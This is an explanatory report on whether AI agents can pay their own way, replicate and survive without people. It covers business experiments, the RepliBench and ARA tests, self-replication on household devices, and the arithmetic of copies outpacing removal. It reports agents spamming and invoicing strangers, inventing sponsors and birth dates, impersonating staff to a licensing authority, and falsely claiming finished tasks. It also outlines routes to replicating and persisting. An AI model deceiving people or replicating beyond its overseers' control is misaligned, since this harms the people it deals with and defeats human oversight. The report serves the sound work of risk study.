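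The true loss may be larger than the $40,000 missing from the budget, because Andon Labs was probably paying some of the shop's costs from other funds. If the budget fell by $40,000 while $20,000 came in, the shop spent about $60,000. Rent at $7,500 a month would account for $37,500 of that, which leaves little for stock and two people's wages in San Francisco, let alone $20,000 of computing.

Ordinary business mistakes explain some of the poor sales. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. An SFGate reporter, whom Slashdot quotes, found no other customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon. To buy a drink, the reporter had to speak to Luna through a telephone receiver, although a clerk was standing there.

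Luna was also slow to notice problems. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. After staff at Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the policy, Luna recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. A self-sufficient agent would have to find this kind of failure without a prompt.

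An agent called Mona has run Andon Labs' café in Stockholm since April 2026. Many Swedish suppliers ask for BankID, a digital proof of identity that an AI can't have. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that this raised the café's costs, and that Mona signed a three-year fixed-price contract with the utility Vattenfall instead of looking for the cheapest electricity. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and spent $106 on delivery fees by placing ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours.

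The café was still not profitable in November, despite the word "boomed" in that title, and Andon Labs had by then switched Mona to a newer OpenAI model. Over the summer, Mona had noticed that unsold pastries were being thrown away and stopped ordering fresh food altogether, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). That ended the waste, but a barista said that groups of customers came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left. Mona's records showed the waste but not these lost sales, which were the bigger problem.

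### Online businesses

An online business needs no lease and few staff, so it should suit an agent better. In an early attempt, Andon Labs gave each of four agents a radio station and $20. Over five months, only the Gemini station found a real sponsor, for $45. The Grok station announced sponsors that did not exist, according to Webmasto's *Yapay zeka ajanları şimdi de radyo yayını yapıyor*.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a tougher test from August 2026. Seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours, and were told to make as much money as possible. They had no revenue apart from $5 that the Grok agent paid itself. They spent $360 of their starting money, while Bottleneck Labs paid around $2,800 for inference. At about $133 per agent per day, an average agent that had to pay for its own inference would have used up its $300 on the third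 day, even if it bought nothing else.

The agents had permission to act, and they sent 2,797 emails. One collected the addresses of job seekers and sent them repeated advertisements, and the agent using Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent 50 invoices to strangers for work they had not ordered. Yet the paid advertising reached almost nobody, and the businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors in total. Nearly every agent chose to sleep most of the time, including one that slept for over 40 hours in a row.

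On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published a test of stronger models called *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in which agents invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. The rules required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and banned unsolicited messages and selling anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money.

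| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending, excluding computing | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | About $450 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | About $1,710 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | About $1,410 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did the least. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, and it interpreted the 24-hour rule too literally and turned away paying customers. The ranking would favour Astra less if each business had paid for its own inference, because an agent would then lose money while it waited. At Bottleneck Labs' average of $133 a day, 77 hours would add about $430 to each business's loss, which is more than any of the three models lost on average. The real figure could be quite different, because the models and their workloads differed.

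Fable's results are more encouraging than its second place suggests. It earned 41 cents for every dollar it spent, not counting computing costs. Its best business, which prepared energy-code reports for builders, made four sales worth $316 and lost $134, recovering about 70% of its costs. Fable turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, while human-run businesses typically manage about 4%. At the human rate, with the same prices and no extra costs, its revenue would have been roughly $1,640 against spending of $1,710. A better web page could therefore bring the businesses close to break-even before computing costs. Andon Labs says that frontier models are getting close to running a profitable business.

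The models also differed in how they handled having no legal identity. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Neon made up dates of birth twice, promised customers things it did not yet have, and did tasks itself that the others sent to a person. Neon was the most independent agent in this test and the most willing to give false information, but it lost the most money.

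The best reported growth comes from an agent system that took over existing businesses. Skyfall AI, a start-up, bought three small digital businesses and put a network of agents called Steve in charge. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business has raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another is about 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. After two agents got stuck passing a website update back and forth, Steve changed its rules and now has a coordinating agent to settle such disputes.

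These are the company's own figures, and they measure revenue, not profit. A business can double its sales and still lose money if advertising and computing cost more than the extra sales bring in. The businesses Skyfall bought also already had customers, so the agents expanded existing demand, which takes skill, but a different skill from finding the first customer.

### Agents funded by cryptocurrency

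Some developers have tried to make AI agents fund themselves by giving them cryptocurrency wallets and letting them raise money online. Qu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social media account and a wallet, and Spore.fun, a platform where agents can reproduce, evolve and compete. The publicity for these projects is dramatic. A 2025 BBC headline called Truth Terminal a "crypto millionaire", and Spore.fun announced that its agents "breed & evolve".

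Qu and colleagues consider such systems limited in their economics and their ability to adapt. Most have a single source of income, usually issuing meme coins, which are joke cryptocurrencies whose price depends on attention. Selling a coin can pay for servers, so it would count as income under the break-even condition. But a wallet that holds a million dollars in such a coin may bring in much less when the agent tries to sell it. Buyers may also want the coin because an AI issued it, in which case the income would shrink as similar agents became common. A change in a platform's rules could also end the income.

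Reports of income from ordinary online work are scarce. One developer wrote on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax, an AI company, claims that one of its models can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that rate, a week of continuous running would cost $168, leaving $32 for everything else. The two figures come from different systems and from people with something to promote, so they show only that the idea of an agent covering its own costs is no longer absurd. The post also covers a single week, and the income may not last, because websites that pay by traffic tend to react when someone floods them with automated articles.

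### What people still supplied

In all the business experiments, people supplied much of what the business needed before the agent made its first decision, and they kept supplying things afterwards.

| Experiment | Before the start | While it ran | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office vending machines | Machines and space in client companies' offices | Restocking and some ordering, for a fee | Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) |
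| Andon Market | $100,000, a lease, permits and a credit card | Computing, legal employment of the staff, monitoring, and review of a dismissal | bzh.life, News Anyway, etailment |
| Andon Café | The agent's model and software | A replacement model, and all the work of making and serving coffee | Kenh14 |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven agents | $300 each, computers, bank accounts, payment processing and email | Inference, and staff who stopped two runs and cancelled the invoices | Bottleneck Labs |
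| MMM-Bench | $1,000 per business, bank accounts, debit cards, payment processing and web hosting | Computing, and apparently someone who could take on tasks | Faisal |
| Skyfall's three businesses | Working companies with existing customers | An owner who sets the direction and approves the most important decisions | Stanciuc |

An agent could rely on some of these supplies and still be economically self-sufficient, as long as its income eventually covered their cost. Human founders also borrow starting capital, rent premises and hire staff. The vending machine arrangement comes closest to this, because the agents could ask for physical help and the business paid a fee for it. Staff at Andon Labs check Luna's behaviour and, according to etailment, have had to correct it on labour law several times. The shop benefits from this work without necessarily paying for it, so a full account of its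 costs would include those hours.

Legal standing is harder for an agent to buy. Everyone who works at the shop is legally an employee of Andon Labs, and people at Andon Labs deal with the pay when Luna cancels a shift. Qu and colleagues note that agents can now hire people for physical jobs through platforms, but someone still has to be liable if a worker is hurt. Cryptocurrency solves part of the payment problem but doesn't help an agent get a lease or an alcohol licence. To get round this, Mona impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the licensing authority.

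The agents did not buy their own computing. When a Sherwood News journalist asked Luna where it ran, it replied that Andon Labs handled all the computing and that it could not see every detail of the system. Someone else could turn Luna off, move it or replace its model without its agreement, however profitable the shop was. Luna would be at the second of Qu and colleagues' levels only if it controlled the money and bought the inference itself.

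### Would more time, looser rules or cheaper models help?

Seventy-seven hours is a short time for a new business to become profitable. Many successful companies lose money for months, and most people given $1,000 would probably not have a profitable company 77 hours later. Businesses also pay for advertising and set-up before they have repeat customers. The sample of 15 attempts is small too. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to make a profit, 15 failures would be compatible with a chance of profit as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. MMM-Bench is therefore strong evidence that these agents don't reliably make money quickly, but it is weak evidence about what the best of a thousand attempts would do.

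The longer runs are less open to this objection. The shop had five months and the café about seven, and neither had become profitable, although Andon Labs gave them newer models along the way. People often fail at these businesses too. If Petersson is right, the vending machine at Anthropic did improve over a year, but partly because people changed the agent's tools and organisation.

Simulations can cover much longer periods. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year, dealing with hostile suppliers and delayed deliveries, and each model's score is an average over five runs. This tests whether an agent can stay coherent over a very long task, which would be slow and expensive to test with a real business. But the designers of a simulation decide how its customers behave, so an agent that does well has shown that it can serve existing demand. The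 online experiments suggest that an agent's main difficulty is creating demand.

The rules of MMM-Bench may also have held the models back. They banned unsolicited messages, which many small firms use to find their first clients, and all 12 sales came through Google Ads. Astra's refusals look more like caution than inability, and a developer could probably train or instruct an agent to be less careful. Bottleneck Labs' experiment is some evidence against the idea that the ban on messages held the models back, since its agents sent many messages to strangers and earned nothing. But those agents had less money and used older models, and one sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. A capable agent sending a few good messages might do better than either group.

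Agents that break the law might also earn more than these did. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue could find illicit work more profitable than honest work and drift towards it, even if its developer never intended that. Phishing and other fraud don't require a shop, a licence or satisfied customers. The experiments are weak evidence on this because the people running them stopped the agents that misbehaved. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices as soon as recipients complained, so nobody knows how many would have paid. According to etailment, Petersson has said that more ruthless models were more profitable in tests, though this finding concerns hard dealing in business, not crime.

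Costs are falling. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, and that it scored higher on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Savings like these could turn a loss into a profit for an agent that already has customers, but they would do much less for the businesses above. Even if Luna's computing had been free, the shop's $20,000 of revenue would not have covered its $37,500 rent. No price cut would have made Bottleneck Labs' agents profitable, since they had no revenue.

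Cheaper computing could also lower what an agent can charge. In the invented example, suppose the daily cost falls by two-thirds, to about $12. If every rival saves as much and the price of a job also falls by two-thirds, to about $33, the agent still needs a 35% success rate. The agent benefits from cheaper computing only while prices depend on what human workers charge for the same work. That could be a long time in trades where customers are slow to trust a machine, but an agent also finds it hardest to get its first customer there.

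Qu and colleagues accept that high costs and low revenue are a valid concern in the near term and help explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. But they argue that an agent could be profitable in one narrow trade, or only some of the time, without being good at business in general. This seems right, and Fable's reports for builders are a possible example. Each is a specific document that some customers need quickly and that a model can produce almost without help. With a few more sales for the same advertising spending, that service would have made a profit before computing costs. Whether it could have continued would then have depended on the inference bill, how soon other agents began to offer the same report, and whether Andon Labs kept the bank account open.

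## Can an AI system copy itself and stay running?

An agent that earned enough to pay its bills would still stop if somebody switched off the one machine it ran on. Copies on other machines would protect it, so Qu and colleagues place replication one level above breaking even. Researchers have tested parts of this ability since 2023, mostly in sandboxes, isolated computers where an agent can do no harm. The strongest systems can now complete all the steps of replication in simplified tests. Researchers have much less evidence on how long the copies would last once people started removing them.

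### Where ARA came from

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), a team at METR, introduced the term ARA in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They count a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install itself on new systems and improve itself
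- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another

The definition was meant to help assessors estimate the most harm a system could do. If a system can't support itself, the damage depends largely on how people use it and how many copies they run. If it can, an assessor has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years. The definition doesn't require the system to escape from its developer, because someone might leak or steal the weights.

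The team built four agents from GPT-4 and an early Claude model and gave them 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file to adapting an existing model to handle longer texts. The team chose tasks easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), so that an agent that failed them would almost certainly be incapable of ARA. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they didn't recover when something went wrong. One agent researched the wrong person because two people shared a name.

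Even these tests measured task capability more than independence. Agents often failed to open accounts with online services, so for most tasks the researchers provided the accounts. An agent that had to set up a model on a rented server, for example, started with a working cloud account. The researchers concluded that the agents were far from capable of ARA, but warned that their tests could not rule ARA out for the next generation of models.

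Some safety researchers later complained that others had misunderstood ARA. In their account, it began as a convenient benchmark because it was easier to measure than the dangers people really worried about, and a system that couldn't even rent a server was unlikely to do anything much worse. Over time, people came to treat ARA as a threat in its own right. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan et al., 2025), for example, calls ARA a "threat model" and describes self-replication as an essential step towards AI going out of control. The 2023 paper partly encourages this reading by listing harms that a large population of copies could cause.

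Critics doubt that autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) would be the most dangerous route for systems of roughly human ability. Such a system would have to avoid being shut down while keeping pace with AI companies that have far more computing power. An ordinary firm could also run the same agent for profit, with legal accounts and no need to hide, and would probably undercut the system in hiding. Others reply that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and that a single surviving copy could start the process again. The critics seem right that ARA is neither necessary nor sufficient for a disaster, but the ability is worth measuring because a system that has it is harder to switch off.

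### How RepliBench divides the problem

The most detailed public tests come from Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, which AISI published in 2025. They asked what an agent would need to copy itself across the internet, then divided each answer into smaller abilities until they reached ones they could test. They adapted this approach from fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out how a system could fail. It produced 86 tasks in 20 families, under four headings.

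| Ability | What the agent has to do | How the best models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or computers to run new copies | Well at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed an identity check of the kind that financial firms use |
| Obtaining weights | Get hold of its own weights | Succeeded where security was simple, and struggled against realistic defences |
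| Replicating onto compute | Set up a working copy on another machine | Could do parts of it, but struggled overall |
| Persistence | Keep its access to machines for long periods | Struggled to set up anything robust |

The tests ran in a sandbox that, where possible, simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors, according to AISI's *RepliBench* announcement. This was the responsible choice, but it means an agent could pass without dealing with a real bank or a wary cloud provider.

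Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the final paper, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model can score above 50% while failing most attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. Outside the test, a model might not get ten attempts, because a provider might suspend the account after the second failure.

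The scores are also old. The *RepliBench* page on TakeoverBench, a public tracker, has not been updated for 13 months and still lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the top with 68%. Today's leading models would very probably score higher.

### What failing or passing the parts can tell us

AISI's argument depends on all four abilities being necessary for replication. If they are, an agent that lacks one probably can't replicate, however good it is at the other three. A developer can use a failure on these tests as evidence that a model is safe to release.

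This reasoning is sound, but a failed test rules out only the routes that depend on the ability it measures. An agent whose weights are already public doesn't have to obtain them from a secure server. An agent paid in cryptocurrency may never need to pass a bank's identity check, and a human accomplice could pass one for it. Black and colleagues accept this last point, writing that the full capability could soon emerge through improvement in the weak areas "or with human assistance".

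Evaluators also have to know that the model was trying. AISI found that models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or refused once they noticed the environment was a simulation. A refusal is reassuring about the released model, but it doesn't show much about what the model could do if someone trained the refusals away. In the 2023 study, the researchers overrode refusals to measure ability rather than willingness.

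Passing a test of every stage is weaker evidence about the whole task than failing one, because the risk of failure builds up over the stages. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a study in which an agent passed three stages about 80%, 53% and 88% of the time, with ready-made helper tools for the last stage. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of around 37%. The actual rate could be higher if the agent can retry a failed stage, or lower if a failure alerts someone. Separate tests also start each stage from a clean state, whereas in a real sequence a small mistake in the first stage can spoil the third.

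Models have improved quickly at the component tasks of self-replication. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computers, and worst at setting up copies and keeping access to them. AISI judged that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate.

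The early stages mostly involve using websites that companies design to be easy for customers. Staying on a machine for months requires maintenance and also depends on what other people do, which is harder to include in a test. *SOCK* (2025), a rival benchmark, responded to this gap. Its paper criticises earlier experiments for often leaving out persistence and giving too little weight to limits on computing power and the money to pay for it. It also notes that no standard benchmark tested self-replication from end to end.

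### Results from 2026

Several tests now cover the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed that some AI agents could break into deliberately vulnerable test machines and get copies of a model running there, though most of the models tested failed more often than they succeeded.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", but could not have made them highly robust. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

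In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), of Anthropic, reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that even small models might soon be able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could already do many of the steps, but made mistakes when combining them. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

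This result matters because a system running on someone else's television box would have no cloud bill. The box's owner pays for the hardware and electricity, so the system could keep running without meeting the break-even condition or becoming economically self-sufficient. Like a parasite, it would depend on people as much as any other agent does, but without their consent. It would also be hard to switch off, because there would be no single company or data centre to contact.

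So far, models capable enough to replicate have generally needed expensive computers, where an unexplained workload tends to show up on somebody's bill, while models small enough for cheap devices have made too many mistakes. Zhou and Freeman's results suggest that small models are catching up. In one of their tests, a model with only 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. This is only one of many steps in replication, but ordinary malware (harmful software) can't work out how to do it on an unfamiliar device by itself.

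### Copying, rebuilding and teaching

The second A in ARA stands for adaptation, and a system that only copies itself may not adapt. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Hintze, who studies artificial life, examined which methods of reproduction would let a language model evolve as living things do. Evolution requires that offspring also reproduce, that they inherit differences, and that some of those differences lead to more offspring than others. Hintze compared five methods and tested three of them.

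| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Cost of one copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the file of weights | The exact weights | Copying a file | Replicates, but cannot evolve |
| Write a program that trains the offspring | The program, with occasional errors | Training a tiny model | Replicates, and selection improves it |
| Copy the weights with random changes | The changed weights | Copying a file | Populations died out, stopped changing, or improved slightly and stalled |
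| Teach a child model | The program and part of the parent's knowledge | Days on one graphics processor | Copies the program almost exactly and the knowledge only in part |
| Copy the weights and train the copy further | The weights and a varying set of training texts | One short training run | Not tested |

Selection acts on differences, and exact copies of a system's weights have none. If some of a million such copies survive, they will be no better suited to surviving than the rest were. A copy can still adapt without evolving, by changing its plans, its notes or the software around it, as agents already do when a strategy fails.

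The second way uses a tiny language model that outputs a text Hintze calls its genome. This text is a program that creates a new model and trains it on the same text, so the new model learns to output the genome too, and the cycle repeats. Sometimes a model gets a character wrong, and its offspring can inherit this mutation. In three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and the mutations in the others all broke the program. When Hintze added text that the program ignores, some mutations were harmless and passed to later generations.

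Hintze then started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor replicator that copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. Each member had the same computing budget, so those that copied accurately and with less computation left more working offspring. After 16 generations, the rate of exact copying had risen to 92%, mostly because of two mutations. The population evolved to copy better without anyone selecting which models reproduced, though the models had at most about 1.2 million parameters and could do nothing but copy themselves.

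Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first of these genomes. Hintze then gave other models a description of the task and up to five rounds, with an error report after each failure. Five of nine flagship models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote a genome whose offspring also replicated. Of the other four, Grok 4.7 and Nemotron 3 Ultra never produced a working genome, a third model was unavailable, and Anthropic's content filter blocked the direct request to Claude Opus 5.5. Two of seven open-weight models, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, also succeeded, but none of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally did. A flagship model that writes such a program has made a tiny replicator but has not copied itself.

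The third way, copying the weights with random changes, mostly failed to combine easy copying with evolution because the same changes affected both the useful parts of the model and the parts that do the copying. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. Twelve others survived by disabling their own mutation, after which every child was identical to its parent and evolution stopped. Selection tends to favour accurate copying, and software, unlike any organism, can copy itself perfectly.

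Hintze tested whether a useful model could reproduce by teaching, using Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, as the parent. The parent generated text, and an untrained model learned from it. After 2 billion tokens, which took about two days on a rented professional processor or three on a high-end consumer one, the child could copy the genome well. But its margin over chance on a set of benchmarks was only about a third of its parent's. The parent had been trained on about 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times as many. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

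A good copy would take much longer than the two-day run. Hintze estimates 10 to 16 days for a child trained on 10 billion tokens, so training 100 children on one consumer processor would take around four and a half years. The computing needed also grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The two-day run cost about $100 to $200 in hardware rental. With the same number of tokens, a model 1,000 times larger would cost about $100,000 to $200,000 per child, and the child would probably be a poor copy because it would have more to learn.

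No model in these experiments could write a replicator and was also small enough to reproduce by teaching. The smallest that wrote one has 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. But the computing that teaching requires is little reassurance about ARA, because a large model can copy its weights as easily as moving a file. Hintze did not test copying the weights and then training the copy further, which seems a more realistic way for a capable system to change over generations. All of Hintze's tiny replicators also depended on a sandbox that ran their programs and supplied the computing, though Hintze points out that no organism is fully independent either.

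### Copies must appear faster than they are removed

Whether a population of copies lasts depends on two rates. Let b be the number of new copies that appear each day as a share of the existing ones, and d the share that stop running or that people remove. If there are N copies today, tomorrow there will be

N × (1 + b − d)

so the population grows only when b is greater than d. If 5% are added and 8% removed each day, the population shrinks by 3% a day and halves in about 23 days. A population of 1,000 would take about 227 days to fall to a single copy. If the two rates changed places, it would double in about 23 days.

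A population of AI copies grows only if the average copy produces more than one successor before it stops. Epidemiologists use the same rule for infections. If 8% of copies are removed each day, a copy lasts 12.5 days on average. At a replication rate of 5% a day, it produces about 0.6 new copies in that time, so the population shrinks. Defenders can therefore stop the growth without finding every copy, as long as they find copies quickly enough.

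If an agent has to cover its own costs, profit limits b. The invented agent from the previous section made an average profit of $15 a day and needed about $350 in reserve to be reasonably safe from running out of money. If it gave each new copy a $350 reserve, it could start one about every 23 days, which makes b about 4.3% a day. If people removed more than 4.3% of the copies each day, the population would shrink even though every copy was profitable. Copies would compete for the same customers, so b would probably fall as the population grew.

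A system that ran on other people's devices would not have to save up money to expand. Zhou and Freeman think its doubling time could be days. If it doubled every week when nobody interfered, it would grow by about 10% a day, and people would have to remove more than a tenth of the copies daily to shrink it. If it doubled every three days, they would have to remove more than a quarter. This growth could not last forever, because the number of vulnerable devices is limited and owners could secure or replace them.

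Chance matters most at the start, when there are few copies. Suppose b is 8% and d is 5%, so the population should grow on average. If each copy succeeds or fails independently, a population starting with one copy has about a 63% chance of dying out, because that copy may stop before it produces a successor. Starting with ten copies reduces the chance to about 1%. Detection efforts are therefore far more useful early than late.

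Removals are rarely independent, though, which makes large populations more fragile than this suggests. A cloud company might close every account that matches a pattern, or a manufacturer might repair the fault that let the copies in. If a population grows by 3% a day but one such event each month removes 90% of it, it shrinks by about three-quarters each month. An agent that changes its approach after such an event would do better, which is why adaptation belongs in the definition of ARA.

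Tests can provide a rough estimate of the rate at which a system makes copies (b), but little information about the rate at which copies are lost (d), because nobody in a sandbox is trying to remove them. Releasing a replicating system to measure d would be reckless. The best available evidence on d probably comes from ordinary malware, which can survive for years on neglected devices. Malware may overestimate d for an AI agent, which could respond to countermeasures, or underestimate it, because the agent has to move a far larger file and needs far more computing power.

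People may also keep a population going themselves. If 5% of copies are added and 8% removed each day, but enthusiasts or criminals start ten new ones daily from weights that anyone can download, the population settles at about 333 copies, where the daily net loss of 3% equals the ten new arrivals. If people stopped starting new copies, the population would die out within a few months.

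## Could AI systems survive without people?

Even if AI systems copied themselves faster than anyone could remove the copies, they would still need people to generate their electricity and make new chips. To be physically self-sufficient, they would have to do that work themselves, along with all the work that supports it. No AI system is anywhere near this today. Forecasts of when AI systems might become self-sufficient differ by decades, and forecasters disagree more about robots and factories than about how intelligent AI models will become.

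### What it would take

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, proposed calling an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the chips, power plants, factories and robots around it. Cotra wanted a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence (AGI), because commentators were already arguing about whether Claude Opus 4.5 qualified as AGI.

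The AI population would have to do all of these jobs:

1. Keep the power on. Robots would have to run and repair power plants and transmission lines.
2. Maintain the buildings and machines, including the robots themselves, and replace them when they wear out.
3. Make more copies. At first the AIs could fit more copies onto existing chips by making their own code more efficient, but those gains would eventually run out.
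4. Make new chips. This means mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, and etching circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print tiny patterns. The AIs would also need new data centres for the chips and new power plants to supply them.
5. Cope with change. They would have to find substitutes when a material ran short, deal with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

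Cotra thinks the last of these would eventually require science far beyond what people know now.

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, divided the problem differently, into 21 technologies that range from self-repair and spare parts to communication between agents. He estimated that AI could take more than a century to become completely self-sufficient. This is very weak evidence, because he got the estimate by asking language models to rate how difficult each technology was, and both AI and robots have improved a lot since. But his starting point still seems right that an AI that surpassed human intelligence would not automatically be able to maintain itself in the physical world.

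Cotra's definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI could run a power plant through robots, but the plant's owner kept the human staff. If the staff died, the AI might not be able to build and install the robots in time. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to automate their work within a couple of years of AI becoming able to do it, and she wants the definition to make people who doubt this say so. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining workers are essential.

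Self-sufficiency matters particularly for the risk that AIs kill everyone, because AIs that did so before they could survive without people would destroy themselves too. They could take control of the world earlier, while people still worked for them.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and she wrote in a January essay that it might happen within five. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, has a median estimate of fifty years. He gives it a less than 10% chance of happening within twenty years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening.

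They are closer on task capability than you would guess from these numbers. Lee had written on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. But he doesn't think there would be enough good robot bodies for it to use. So two people could agree completely about future test scores and still disagree by forty years about when AI could survive without people.

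### Robot hands and robot lifetimes

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra mainly blames their bad brains, which AI progress would fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours. Human hands have a huge number of touch sensors and can move very precisely, while robots have difficulty picking things up without crushing them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that developers can't collect the right training data because robots lack the sensors to record what a hand feels. The usual reply is that robots may not need to copy the human body. Self-driving cars, for example, have cameras that are worse than human eyes, but they also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

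Durability worries Lee at least as much. He describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He gives the example of Starship, a company whose robots are boxes on wheels that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. When he visited in about 2020, they worked well and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company is much bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but suspects repairs, human labour and thin margins.

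Durability helps determine whether a robot population can sustain itself without people, as well as how much it costs. Suppose that making one new robot takes 30 days of another robot's work, including its share of the mining, parts and electricity. A robot that breaks for good after a week can't replace itself, and adding more robots doesn't help, because each has the same shortfall. In an economy with people, human labour can make up that shortfall. A robot that lasts 300 days could make ten successors. Likewise, copies of software die out unless the average copy produces at least one successor.

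Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably as production grows, but he thought reliability was harder to predict. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could say how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

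Production of humanoid robots is growing very quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that companies shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier. The firm expected more than 50,000 for the whole year. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 in the first half and expects half a million a year by 2030.

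The table below gives dates from a simple extrapolation of these figures. Cotra said that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies, and the table uses five million. Lee said that replacing people would take 100 million or a billion.

| Growth in yearly production | Five million built by | 100 million built by |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year, roughly Counterpoint Research's projection for 2026 | 2030 | 2033 |
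| Grows by about 70% a year, as Smart Analytics Global's forecast implies | 2033 | 2039 |

If these trends continued, the number of robots alone wouldn't rule out Cotra's forecast. But the table counts robots companies have built, and many would have broken by then. A trend that starts from 50,000 robots a year could also flatten long before it reaches a million.

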